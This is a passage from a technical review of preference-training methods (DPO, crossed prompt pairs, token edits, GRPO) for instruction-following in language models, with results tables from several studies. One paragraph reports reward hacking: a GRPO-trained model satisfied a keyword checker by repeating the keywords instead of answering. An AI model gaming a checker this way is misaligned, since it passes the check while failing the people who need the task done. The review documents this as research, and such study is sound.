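A dataset can also cancel $a(y)$ without using any pair twice. For example, three prompts could require different endings, and each rejected story could have an ending that another prompt requires.

| Chosen ending | Rejected ending |
|---|---|
| The devil is in the details. | All's well that ends well. |
| All's well that ends well. | They lived happily ever after. |
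| They lived happily ever after. | The devil is in the details. |

Every ending appears once on each side, so if $a(y)$ is a preference among endings, its contributions to the three margins add up to zero, as they do in crossed pairs.

The rejected endings need to vary as well as the required ones. If all three rejected stories ended with "They lived happily ever after", the model could fit every pair by avoiding that sentence. This is a risk when the rejected responses are the model's own failures, because a model may fail in the same few ways across many prompts.

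Word limits are easy to balance because half the prompts can require at most 100 words and the other half more than 100. A ban on commas is harder to balance because IFEval has a constraint type that forbids commas but none that requires them. In pairs built from its constraint types, commas would be rejected far more often than chosen.

The cancellation is also only approximate in practice. The three endings would usually follow three different stories, and a large model could learn a separate score for each whole text.

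### Finding a prompt that the failed response satisfies

Wang and colleagues built crossed pairs from a model's own near misses. They had the student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, answer each of 2,000 prompts from IFBench's training data three times. Of the 6,000 responses, 3,420 satisfied some but not all of their constraints, and 2,428 of those satisfied at least half.

The student then rewrote these near misses itself, using hints from a stronger teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each hint listed the violated constraints, the necessary changes and the facts worth keeping. Wang and colleagues kept a rewrite only if it satisfied every constraint. This gave them 1,443 refined pairs, which they call forward pairs.

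To reverse a pair, the teacher wrote a new prompt that replaced each constraint the failed response had violated with one describing what that response had done. For a story that wrongly ended with "They lived happily ever after", the new prompt might ask for a fairy tale with exactly that closing sentence. Deleting the original constraint wouldn't be enough, because the corrected story would also be a good answer to a prompt with no required ending.

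Most near misses never reached this stage. The teacher first excluded responses with factual errors, faulty logic, unsafe content or missing parts, since the aim was to keep only responses that would be right under some other reasonable prompt. For the 316 that remained, a separate judging step checked five things:

- The new prompt read like a normal request.
- It didn't ask for a copy of the response.
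- The failed response satisfied it completely.
- The correction was clearly worse under it.
- The failed response was coherent, truthful and safe.

This left 282 reverse pairs, about one for every five forward pairs.

People mostly agreed with the reversed labels. Three annotators judged each of 200 held-out examples without knowing which response had originally failed. In 99% of cases, the majority preferred that response under the new prompt.

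The two responses in a pair weren't always close. In one example, the question was which country has the world's largest clock, and the response had to meet constraints on language, first word, keyword and postscript. The student described Russia, the largest country by area, while the correction described a clock in Mecca. Wang and colleagues present this as an unusually difficult case, and most of the reversed pairs involved format or wording.

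### Which response the model favours under the second prompt

Wang and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train one copy of the student on the forward pairs alone and another on the forward and reverse pairs together. After 100 updates, they tested both models on 146 held-out crossed pairs. A model ranks a pair correctly if training has raised the right response's log-probability per token more than the wrong one's.

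The table includes two controls that match the number of added pairs: one repeats 282 forward pairs, and the other adds 282 pairs whose prompts come from mechanically reversing the violated constraints. The last two columns apply the formulas above to the average margins that Wang and colleagues reported.

| Training pairs | Correct, original prompt | Correct, second prompt | Margin, original prompt | Margin, second prompt | Response-only part | Prompt-dependent part |
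|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 99.3% | 6.8% | 0.541 | −0.349 | 0.445 | 0.096 |
| Plus 282 repeated forward pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% | 0.517 | −0.334 | 0.426 | 0.092 |
| Plus 282 mechanical reversals | 95.9% | 32.9% | 0.213 | −0.057 | 0.135 | 0.078 |
| Plus 282 reverse pairs | 100.0% | 62.3% | 0.293 | 0.011 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Every margin is zero before training, so the 6.8% means that the model trained on corrections alone usually favoured the correction even under a prompt written to fit the failed response. About four-fifths of the average margin on the original prompts came from the response-only part. This is the clearest evidence so far that refined pairs under a single prompt can teach a model mainly to avoid a kind of response.

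The reverse pairs cut the response-only part by about two-thirds and raised the prompt-dependent part by more than half. The mechanical reversals cut the response-only part just as much but didn't raise the prompt-dependent part. Reversing the labels alone can apparently weaken a general preference for the corrections, but only the pairs whose second prompt described what the failed response had done made the preference depend more on the prompt.

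The results were similar across three training seeds, averaging 8.0% for forward pairs and 65.5% with reverse pairs. But even with reverse pairs, the average margin under the second prompt was close to zero. The model also ranked only 75.9% of the 282 reverse pairs in its training data correctly, perhaps because most forward pairs had no reversed partner and still rewarded preferring a response regardless of the prompt.

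These figures also measure how the model ranks responses rather than what it writes. They compare the trained model with the reference model, which may already have assigned the failed response a much higher probability under the second prompt. A model could therefore rank a pair wrongly by this measure and still write the correct response.

The comparison with mechanical reversal also gives the full method an advantage, because the test prompts came from the same teacher and procedure as its training prompts. When Kimi-K2.6 wrote and checked the test prompts instead, mechanical reversal reached 37.1% and the full method 59.6%. This makes it less likely that the gap comes from Gemini's wording, but Kimi followed the same procedure, which could still contribute to the gap. A test on mechanically reversed prompts would show whether each method does best on prompts like those it was trained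 on.

### Benchmark scores and response length

The next table gives the benchmark results after 100 updates. In the shuffled version, Wang and colleagues kept the reversed labels but attached each pair to a second prompt written for a different pair. The IFEval and IFBench scores are averages of the four standard measures.

| Benchmark | Original model | Forward only | Shuffled reverse pairs | Mechanical reversals | Reverse pairs |
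|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 33.6 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 90.3 |
| Multi-IF, turn 1 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| Multi-IF, turn 2 | 78.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Multi-IF, turn 3 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Forward pairs helped on the first turn of a conversation but made the model worse on later turns. Reverse pairs removed that decline. About half of the advantage of reverse pairs over forward pairs on later turns also appeared with shuffled prompts, which contain no useful information about the constraint. The shuffled pairs still oppose a general preference for the corrections, so this half of the advantage probably comes from a smaller $a(y)$ rather than from better attention to constraints.

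The IFEval gain is smaller than it appears in the table. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds, the averages were 87.8 with only forward pairs and 88.8 with reverse pairs, and no run with reverse pairs reached 90.3. On IFBench, a forward-only model saved after 60 updates scored 36.2, higher than the model with reverse pairs, but it did worse on the later turns of Multi-IF.

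Adding more reverse pairs didn't keep helping. With 30 reverse pairs for every 100 forward pairs, the IFBench average fell to 32.8, lower than with forward pairs alone.

The most striking side effect was longer responses. The original model's IFBench responses averaged 1,584 tokens, compared with 5,920 after training on forward pairs and 2,565 with reverse pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forward-only model wrote longer responses to cover more constraints. That would be a response-only habit, since few prompts call for answers nearly four times as long. But training used sequences of at most 1,536 tokens and generation stopped at 8,192, so the model may also have had trouble ending its responses.

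Forward-only training also showed signs of likelihood displacement, since the chosen responses had become less likely by update 100. With reverse pairs, the chosen responses stayed more likely than they were at the start.

### Pairs that differ only in an argument value

Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure for function calling, in which a model requests an action by writing a function's name and its argument values. The two responses call the same function and differ only in those values, and each is right for a different request. For example, one call might book a table for four and the other a table for two.

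They trained on 342 forward pairs, with and without 51 reverse pairs.

| Measure | Forward only | With reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking under the second prompt | 75.9% | 82.4% |
| Exact call written under the second prompt | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Exact call written under both prompts | 44.3% | 48.9% |

The last two rows measure what the model writes, which addresses one objection to the earlier experiment. The gains are modest, but crossed pairs seem to affect generation as well as ranking.

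More surprisingly, the model reached 75.9% here with forward pairs alone, far above the 6.8% in the instruction-following experiment. One possible reason is that when two responses are nearly identical, the model has little basis for learning to prefer one regardless of the prompt. If so, this would be an advantage of minimal-difference pairs.

But function calls differ from stories in other ways. A party of two is wrong for one request and right for another, so across the data each argument value may be chosen about as often as it is rejected, like the three endings in the earlier table. The right value also often appears in the request, where the model can copy it. The two experiments also used different prompts, amounts of data and numbers of updates.

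Wang and colleagues sorted 195 held-out pairs by what the failed response got wrong, and the results are also evidence against closeness as the main explanation.

| Failure | Pairs | Correct under the second prompt, forward only | With reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or structure | 91 | 2.2% | 71.4% |
| Required or forbidden words | 37 | 5.4% | 67.6% |
| Several constraints | 53 | 11.3% | 62.3% |
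| Wrong content | 10 | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| Wrong language | 4 | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The two responses in pairs with different content, such as the clock and the country, should be among the least similar, yet forward training did best on these pairs. Apart from the four language pairs, it did worst on format failures, which small edits can often fix. Ten content pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits an explanation based on how consistently the same error appears across training pairs. A missing separator may be wrong in many pairs, while a description of Russia is probably wrong in only one.

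Wang and colleagues don't report how similar the responses in their forward pairs were, so their results can't show whether closer pairs did better. A direct test would train on minimal-difference pairs and independently sampled pairs for the same constraints, then score both models under second prompts.

### Reversing constraints mechanically

The mechanical control follows Reverse Preference Optimization, in which Huang and colleagues reversed unsatisfied constraints to remove conflicts within a pair. The method also produces crossed pairs. For any two responses that satisfy different constraints, they wrote one prompt that the first response fully satisfies and another that the second fully satisfies. Each response is chosen under its own prompt and rejected under the other. The two prompts differ only in the constraints that only one of the responses satisfies, so they are nearly a minimal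 pair.

With 5,000 pairs for each method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied every constraint in 70.9% of SysBench instructions after this training and in 66.7% after ordinary DPO. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the crossing, the removal of conflicts or the method's changed loss, which requires a larger margin when the responses differ on more constraints.

Reversing a constraint can also fail. Huang and colleagues checked 500 reversed constraints by hand and found 85.2% perfect, 4.0% slightly wrong but usable and 8.4% unacceptable. In one bad case, the model turned "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" into a requirement to end with a period, but a reply that breaks the original constraint might end with a question mark instead. The remaining 2.4%, such as a statement that the audience is high school girls, had no clear opposite.

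Even a perfect reversal may give the model little to learn from. The constraint in the story prompt reverses to "Don't end with *The devil is in the details*." The story with the happy ending satisfies this, but so does almost any other story. Wang and colleagues' method would instead explicitly ask for the happy ending, which gives the model a specific link between the prompt and the response. This could explain why mechanical reversal weakened the response-only preference without strengthening the prompt-dependent one.

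### A loss over two prompts and two responses

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, put crossed pairs into a single loss. DPO compares two responses under one prompt. Their method, Input-Output Preference Optimization, also compares two prompts for one response. It treats the two matching combinations, $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$, as a group that should score higher than the two mismatched ones. In the notation used here, the loss is

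$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[s(x_1,y_1) + s(x_2,y_2) - s(x_1,y_2) - s(x_2,y_1)\big]\Big)\Big]
$$

The expression in the inner brackets is $M_1 + M_2$, so $a(y)$ cancels within every example. The term that depends only on the prompt also cancels, as in DPO.

Because of this cancellation, the loss neither encourages a response-only preference nor corrects an existing one. If the margins are 10 and −2, the model ranks the second pair wrongly, yet the loss is the same as for margins of 4 and 4. Ordinary DPO on the same crossed pairs scores each margin separately, so its loss is lower for the balanced margins (0.513 per pair) than for the unbalanced ones (0.556).

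To make the data, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2-72B-Instruct add, delete or revise constraints in a prompt so that the original response no longer complied. The same model then answered the new prompt, and they kept only answers that the model scored as satisfying every constraint.

Two of these three operations, deleting and adding a constraint, don't reliably produce crossed pairs. A story that satisfies three constraints still satisfies the remaining two after the model deletes one, so it isn't wrong under the new prompt. If the model adds a constraint, a correct answer to the new prompt also satisfies the old one. Only revising a constraint, such as by requiring a different ending, can make each response wrong under the other's prompt. A final check by the 72B model may have removed some faulty groups, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many.

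They also trained separately on only the comparisons between responses and only the comparisons between prompts from the same crossed data. The table shows the share of prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint under IFEval's strict rule.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Qwen2-7B, CFBench | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 39.1 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
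| DPO with one prompt per pair | 52.7 | 45.1 | 71.5 | 48.1 |
| Crossed data, responses compared | 56.7 | 46.8 | 77.9 | 48.3 |
| Crossed data, prompts compared | 55.1 | 46.6 | 77.3 | 48.6 |
| Full IOPO loss | 59.9 | 47.0 | 78.2 | 49.9 |

The row that compares only responses shows the results of ordinary DPO on crossed pairs. For Llama, this training achieves nearly all of the full method's 6.7-point advantage over one-prompt DPO on IFEval. For Qwen, it achieves just over half. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the data rather than the new loss.

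This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of crossing, because the two datasets also differ in their rejected responses. For the one-prompt baseline, Zhang and colleagues had the 72B model write a rejected response that followed the constraints less well than the original. In the crossed data, the rejected response is a good answer to a different prompt. A fair control would train on one half of each crossed pair and leave out the half that reverses the preference.

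The full loss also uses about twice as much memory as DPO, and training took 34 hours instead of 26. Zhang and colleagues tried a less resource-intensive version with three of the four combinations, and the average score fell by only 0.48 points. In that version $a(y_1) - a(y_2)$ no longer cancels within an example, so exact cancellation may not be essential when the data contain many different constraints.

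### When two prompts share valid responses

Li and colleagues deliberately include prompts whose valid responses overlap. They distinguish three relations, illustrated here with made-up word limits.

| Relation | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | At most 100 words | At most 150 words |
| Partial overlap | 50 to 100 words | 80 to 150 words |
| Disjoint | At most 100 words | More than 100 words |

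When the two prompts' constraints are disjoint, the pairs are truly crossed, because a response that satisfies one prompt must violate the other. When the constraints partly overlap, one response can satisfy both, as a 90-word response does here. Li and colleagues use such responses as the chosen ones under both prompts, and under each prompt the rejected response satisfies only the other prompt.

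That could teach the model that a new constraint doesn't always require a new answer. But it also brings back a response-only shortcut. The 90-word response is always chosen, so the model can lower the loss by favouring responses of 80 to 100 words under either prompt. The disjoint pairs counteract this shortcut if they cover the same constraints.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on original prompts and on versions with a changed constraint. Each score is the share of prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint. One of the two containment columns covers changes that loosen the constraint, and the other covers changes that tighten it.

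| Training pairs | Original | Containment 1 | Containment 2 | Partial overlap | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Sampled | 75.7 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| Corrected | 74.1 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Cross-relational | 90.7 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 68.8 |

(For corrected pairs on original prompts, one of their tables prints 84.1, but the main results give 74.1.)

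Cross-relational pairs did best on every kind of changed prompt. Corrected pairs, the closest to minimal-difference pairs here, barely helped on disjoint changes. Sampled pairs raised the score on disjoint changes by 11.3 points even though each pair used a single prompt, so training without crossed pairs can also improve results on changed constraints.

The same procedure produced both the changed test prompts and the training prompts for the cross-relational pairs, which gives that method an advantage. The scores also move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests that each changed set has only about 80 prompts.

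When Li and colleagues left out one relation at a time, removing the disjoint pairs hurt most. The score on original prompts fell from 90.7 to 82.9, compared with 84.3 without partial overlap, and 84.7 and 85.9 without each of the two containment types. This fits the identification argument, because only disjoint prompts force a full reversal. But removing any of the four relations lowered the score substantially, so the variety of constraints probably matters too.

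### Passing every version of a prompt

A model that follows constraints should succeed on both the original prompt and the changed one. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* tests this by adding nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts: three that reword it, three that add another constraint, and three that change the constraint or the task. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions.

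| Model | Original prompt | Same prompt ten times, all passed | Ten versions, all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Some drop is inevitable, because a model loses credit if it fails even one of the ten versions. The middle column allows for this, and the scores for ten versions are still 12 to 18 points lower. GPT-5, the best of the 46 models tested, fell from 95.9% to 78.4%.

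In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, the researchers turned 48 IFEval prompts into templates and varied only the number in the word limit, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. A change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. The model was using the prompt in some way, but not reliably enough for success at one limit to predict success at the next.

Training on related prompts helped even without rejected responses. The researchers used supervised learning to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new variants of IFEval prompts, paired with answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had passed the checks. The share of groups in which the model passed all ten versions of a prompt rose from 34.8% to more than 45%. After the same number of updates on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the share fell slightly.

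Varied prompts may therefore teach a model to pay some attention to constraints without any contrast between responses. However, the training and test variants came from the same original prompts, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. The answers in the two datasets also came from different sources, so the gain may partly reflect better answers.

### Evidence from inside the network

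The same study tested whether a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing text, can be used to predict whether its response will follow the prompt. The researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to make this prediction from the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

The probe was trained on 400 prompts and tested on 1,200 others, half of which the model had followed. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a followed prompt above an unfollowed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

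| Predictor | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| How predictable the prompt's wording is to the model | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.757 | 0.759 |

The hidden states contain some information about whether the model will comply, but the probe may mainly detect which constraints are difficult. Across six models in the study, average accuracy was 99.1% for adding a title and 79.7% for writing entirely in capitals, so recognising the type of constraint would help the probe predict compliance.

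The probe also doesn't show what preference training changes, because the researchers didn't compare the same model before and after DPO. They could train a probe on each version to identify the required ending from the hidden state just before the last sentence of a shared story. If DPO made the two endings easier to tell apart, the training would have strengthened the model's internal record of the constraint. If only the probability of the happy ending fell, under both prompts, the model would have learned to avoid the response.

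## Paired responses compared with token edits and reinforcement learning

In a preference pair, only the difference between the two responses shows where a constraint was broken. A developer can also correct the exact tokens that broke the constraint, or use reinforcement learning to score the whole response without marking where it went wrong. The table applies all three methods to a story that should end with "The devil is in the details." but ends with "They lived happily ever after."

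| Method | What the training data contain | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-difference pair with DPO | The story with each ending, and a label | Favours the right ending over the wrong one, while the shared story cancels |
| Token edit | The story up to the mistake, then the right words | Makes the right words more likely at that point |
| Whole-response reward | The story and a low score | Makes every token in the story less likely |

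Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way to train on whole-response rewards, in which the model writes a group of responses to one prompt and a checker scores each of them. Training then makes every token of the above-average responses more likely and every token of the below-average ones less likely, in proportion to

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{SD}}
$$

where $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and SD is the standard deviation of its scores. If one of four stories has the right ending and scores 1 while the others score 0, its $A$ is 1.5 and theirs is −0.5 (using the sample standard deviation). If all four fail, every $A$ is 0 and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

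### Correcting the first wrong token

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared token edits with GRPO and with supervised training. The constraints came from the ReasonIF benchmark and applied to the model's reasoning rather than its answer. The model had to reason in a given language, in capitals, in JSON, without commas, within a word limit or with a disclaimer.

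The edits come from a loop:

1. The model, Qwen3-32B, writes a response.
2. An editor finds the first place where the response breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible.
3. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor checks the new continuation.

The loop ends when the whole response complies. If it still fails after ten edits, the example is dropped. In one example, the model has to reason in Chinese and answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, so the editor substitutes a few Chinese tokens until the model continues in Chinese without further edits. The model then answers in Chinese too, and a last edit switches the answer to English.

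Scripts made the edits for capitals, commas and word limits, and GPT-5 made most of the others. The average correction was shorter than two tokens. Training raises the probability of only the corrected tokens, while a second term in the loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the text it wrote after each correction. The offline version uses only edits to the original model's responses, while in the online version the editor keeps correcting new responses as the model improves.

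The table gives the percentage of responses that complied and the accuracy on 400 olympiad-level maths problems posed without any reasoning instruction. "Same trajectories" means supervised training on every token of the responses used for offline edits.

| Test | Before | Supervised, same trajectories | Supervised, GPT-5's responses | GRPO | Offline edits | Online edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
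| ReasonIF | 13 | 40.3 | 92 | 64 | 87 | 97 |
| Same instructions, new kind of prompt | 21 | 57.1 | 96.8 | 80 | 96.6 | 95 |
| Unseen instructions | 2 | 5 | 63 | 30 | 68.4 | 34 |
| Maths | 61 | 61 | 43 | 60 | 57 | 59 |

The most informative comparison is between offline edits and supervised training on the same trajectories, because the text is identical and only the tokens included in the main loss differ. Restricting that loss to the corrections more than doubled compliance. For word limits, compliance was 99.9% with offline edits and 7% with full trajectories. A 1,000-token response with five corrections has fewer than ten corrected tokens, so over 99% of the supervised loss comes from text that the model already writes.

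The extra term in the loss doesn't explain this gap, since offline edits still reached 85% on ReasonIF without it. The term matters far more for unseen instructions, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. Removing it cut compliance with those instructions from 68.4% to 30%.

Online edits did best on the trained instructions but only half as well as offline edits on the unseen ones. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that once the model has fixed its first mistakes, online edits concentrate on the remaining mistakes within the six trained categories. Offline edits keep the original, broader mix of failures.

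Both kinds of edits reduced mathematical accuracy, by 4 points offline and 2 online. Training on GPT-5's complete responses reduced it by 18 points, while producing about the same compliance as offline edits. Copying another model's reasoning can therefore also teach these instructions, but it lowered accuracy much more than local supervision did.

With GRPO, compliance varied widely by instruction, from 100% for the language of the reasoning to 0% for JSON, which the model had never produced correctly before training. When every response in a group fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, but an editor can always add the opening bracket. GRPO did even worse on a second model, Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, where compliance rose only from 8% to 13%. Offline edits reached 79% on that model, and online edits reached 96%.

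These gains don't show that the model responds to the instruction, because a model that always avoided commas would also comply more often. Yakovleva and colleagues ran the trained models without reasoning instructions but reported only whether the answers were correct, so we don't know whether habits from training remained.

A smaller experiment used constraints on the answer itself. Online edits taught the model to draft an answer, check it against the constraint and revise it if necessary. When told to follow this procedure on IFEval prompts with one constraint, the model improved from 85% to 96% on the three constraint types in its training data but fell from 93% to 91% on the others. It flagged and revised only 18% of the drafts that broke a constraint, although 62% of those revisions worked. The model had apparently learned to look for particular violations more than to check whatever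 the prompt required.

### The untested preference version

Yakovleva and colleagues wrote down a DPO version of their method but left it for future work. It would pair each correction with the words it replaced. Let $s$ be the response up to the mistake, $e$ the correction and $o$ the original words. The reward margin would be

$$
M = \Delta(e \mid x, s) - \Delta(o \mid x, s)
$$

where $\Delta$ is again the change in log-probability since the start of training. This is the margin of a minimal-difference pair whose two responses both stop right after the edit. It would avoid one weakness of full-length pairs, in which identical words after the first difference don't cancel.

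The edit results support the idea behind minimal-difference pairs, that training works better when it concentrates on the few tokens that determine whether a response complies. But they don't show that DPO would learn equally well from such pairs. The loss on an edit can fall only if the correct words become more likely, while DPO can also reduce its loss by making both versions less likely. DPO might also have an advantage, since it trains directly against the original mistake.

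### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO using the same prompts and the same code to check the constraints. They started from two versions of the open model Tülu-3-8B, one with only supervised training and one with general DPO training as well.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
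| Supervised only | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Supervised and DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Supervised and DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

(The starting scores come from a separate comparison and may follow a slightly different scoring rule.)

GRPO scored higher in all four comparisons, but much of its advantage was on familiar constraints. It led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench, whose constraint types were absent from training.

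The DPO pairs were far from minimal. Pyatkin and colleagues took both the passing and the failing responses from five models other than the one being trained, including Llama-3.1-405B and Yi-34B-Chat.

This procedure also favoured easy prompts. Each prompt had up to five constraints. The five models satisfied them all in only 6% to 26% of cases, and they tended to succeed on the same prompts. Of the fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% to prompts with five. The final set had 31,751 prompts. GRPO trained on the same prompts but could learn from 16 new attempts at each, whereas DPO had one fixed pair per prompt.

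The experiment therefore compares one kind of independently sampled pair with reinforcement learning. It can't show how much of the gap comes from interfering factors, from using other models' responses, or from never updating the pairs.

Training on the model's current responses may matter a great deal. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that DPO did slightly better than GRPO when the pairs came from those responses, and that both did much better than DPO on fixed pairs. It tested tasks with checkable answers and general chat requests rather than constraints like these. Still, the results suggest that GRPO's advantage may come largely from fresh responses rather than from the reward itself. SPAR gets part of this benefit by making new pairs in each of its three rounds.

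Whole-response rewards can also teach a model to satisfy the checker while doing the task worse. Pyatkin and colleagues' main GRPO model reached 92.2 on IFEval, but its score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When one prompt asked how a flower shop could maximise its profit and required several keywords, the response just repeated the keywords over and over.

When the researchers made the reward depend partly on a general reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, and the IFEval score reached 86.1. Minimal-difference pairs should be less prone to this problem, because the rejected response addresses the request about as well as the chosen one. Keyword repetition would distinguish the two only if the repair introduced it.

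### Rewards aimed at particular tokens

Reinforcement learning can treat tokens differently. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) adds a second model that predicts which tokens are relevant to each constraint. During GRPO, those tokens get extra credit if the response satisfies the constraint and an extra penalty if it doesn't.

Near-identical responses help train that second model. A language model rewrites compliant responses to break a constraint with as few changes as possible, and another model marks the relevant words. The contrast is similar to that in a minimal-difference pair, but it teaches a model to locate a violation rather than to prefer one response over another.

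The next table gives the share of prompts for which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied every constraint. The reward in the last two rows requires a response to meet them all.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 25.9 |
| DPO | 71.2 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a whole-response reward | 79.7 | 32.0 |
| GRPO with added token rewards | 82.3 | 32.3 |

DPO again did much worse than reinforcement learning, and the pairs were again not minimal. Gemini-3-Pro wrote every chosen response and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct every rejected one, so style could predict the label, as it did in the pairs with Gemma's emojis.

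Adding token rewards improved scores less than switching from DPO to GRPO, and it hardly changed the IFBench score. But crediting the wrong tokens can lower scores substantially. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the IFEval score was 70.4 with random token weights, 83.0 with equal weights and 85.2 with predicted weights.

In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) find the tokens relevant to each constraint without a second model. They run the model over its own response twice, once with the full prompt and once with a single constraint removed. They then give that constraint's reward more weight at the tokens where the model's predictions change most. They assign half of the credit this way and spread the other half evenly.

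This resembles the entropy weights in MuSC, but it compares the full set of predicted probabilities separately for each constraint. When a response correctly ended with a required phrase, about 40% of the measured change fell on that phrase, which made up only 4% of the tokens. For required bullet points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses, the change was spread almost evenly across the tokens, since the checker reads nearly the whole response.

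Models trained with the method fully satisfied more IFBench prompts than models trained with a version of GRPO that scores each constraint separately but spreads the credit evenly. The share rose from 36.4% to 38.8% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and from 35.7% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores varied by 1.5 to 2.6 points between runs, and IFEval scores barely changed. In a test on database queries, shuffling the weights within each response removed the benefit, so the benefit there depended on the weights' positions. Zhai and colleagues didn't repeat that test on constraints.

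The measure is close to constraint attention as defined here, because it tracks how predictions change when the constraint changes. But the method uses it only to distribute credit. Unlike CARL, it doesn't reward the model for becoming more responsive to the prompt.

### Where developers still use pairs

Pairs remain useful when no program can score the response. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses preference training for soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, and then GRPO for hard constraints that code can check, such as valid JSON.

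Each prompt in the first stage has one chosen response and three rejected ones. A strong model writes the rejected responses by answering altered prompts that drop half of the soft constraints, drop all of them, or reverse them. The altered prompts keep the hard constraints, so the responses are meant to differ mostly in things like tone. But the model writes each response separately, so the content can differ too.

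The loss extends DPO to several rejected responses:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\beta \Delta_w}}{e^{\beta \Delta_w} + \sum_{j=1}^{3} e^{\beta \Delta_{l,j}}}\right]
$$

With one rejected response, the loss is the same as ordinary DPO. Using three rejected responses instead of one raised the first stage's IFBench score from 34.0 to 38.4 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The table shows each stage's contribution on that model. Each score is the share of prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint. Only CFBench, of the three benchmarks, includes soft constraints.

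| Training | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 24.4 | 44 |
| Preference training on soft constraints | 79.4 | 38.4 | 46 |
| GRPO on hard constraints | 80.2 | 37.8 | 45 |
| DPO and reinforcement learning, each on all constraints | 84.5 | 41.1 | not reported |
| STAIF | 87.0 | 44.2 | 51 |

The two stages worked better together than either did alone, and separating the constraint types raised scores by about 3 points on the first two benchmarks. Hong and colleagues ran each version only once. They used IFEval to decide when to stop training, so the IFBench results are more trustworthy than the IFEval results.

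Surprisingly, preference training on soft constraints improved the two code-checked benchmarks by 10 and 14 points but CFBench by only 2. The training may have taught the model to follow detailed prompts in general. Some of the gains may also have come from using stronger models, GPT-4.1 and Doubao 1.8, to produce the chosen responses, although supervised training on the same dataset raised IFBench only to 29.2.

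A model can learn soft constraints without pairs. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, a judging model scored them during reinforcement learning. With that approach, the judge's errors affect every update, while a developer can have people check a fixed set of pairs before training. Training on fixed pairs also takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to write new responses. In the GRPO baseline from *Rubrics to Tokens*, writing responses took about 1,160 of 1,390 GPU-hours.

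In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, describe using DPO to improve a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model's writing, instruction following and safety. For the writing pairs, a reward model scored sampled responses, but people wrote and labelled the pairs for constraints. They say they did this because the contrast between two responses teaches the model what the instruction requires, and they cite length control as a success.

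On the team's own test, the average score for instruction following rose only slightly, from 2.143 to 2.178 out of 3, while the writing score rose from 2.469 to 2.593. The constraint pairs were only part of a set of more than 100,000, and the report doesn't say that the two responses in each pair were nearly identical. It shows that developers still consider hand-made constraint pairs worth the effort, but not how much those pairs contributed.

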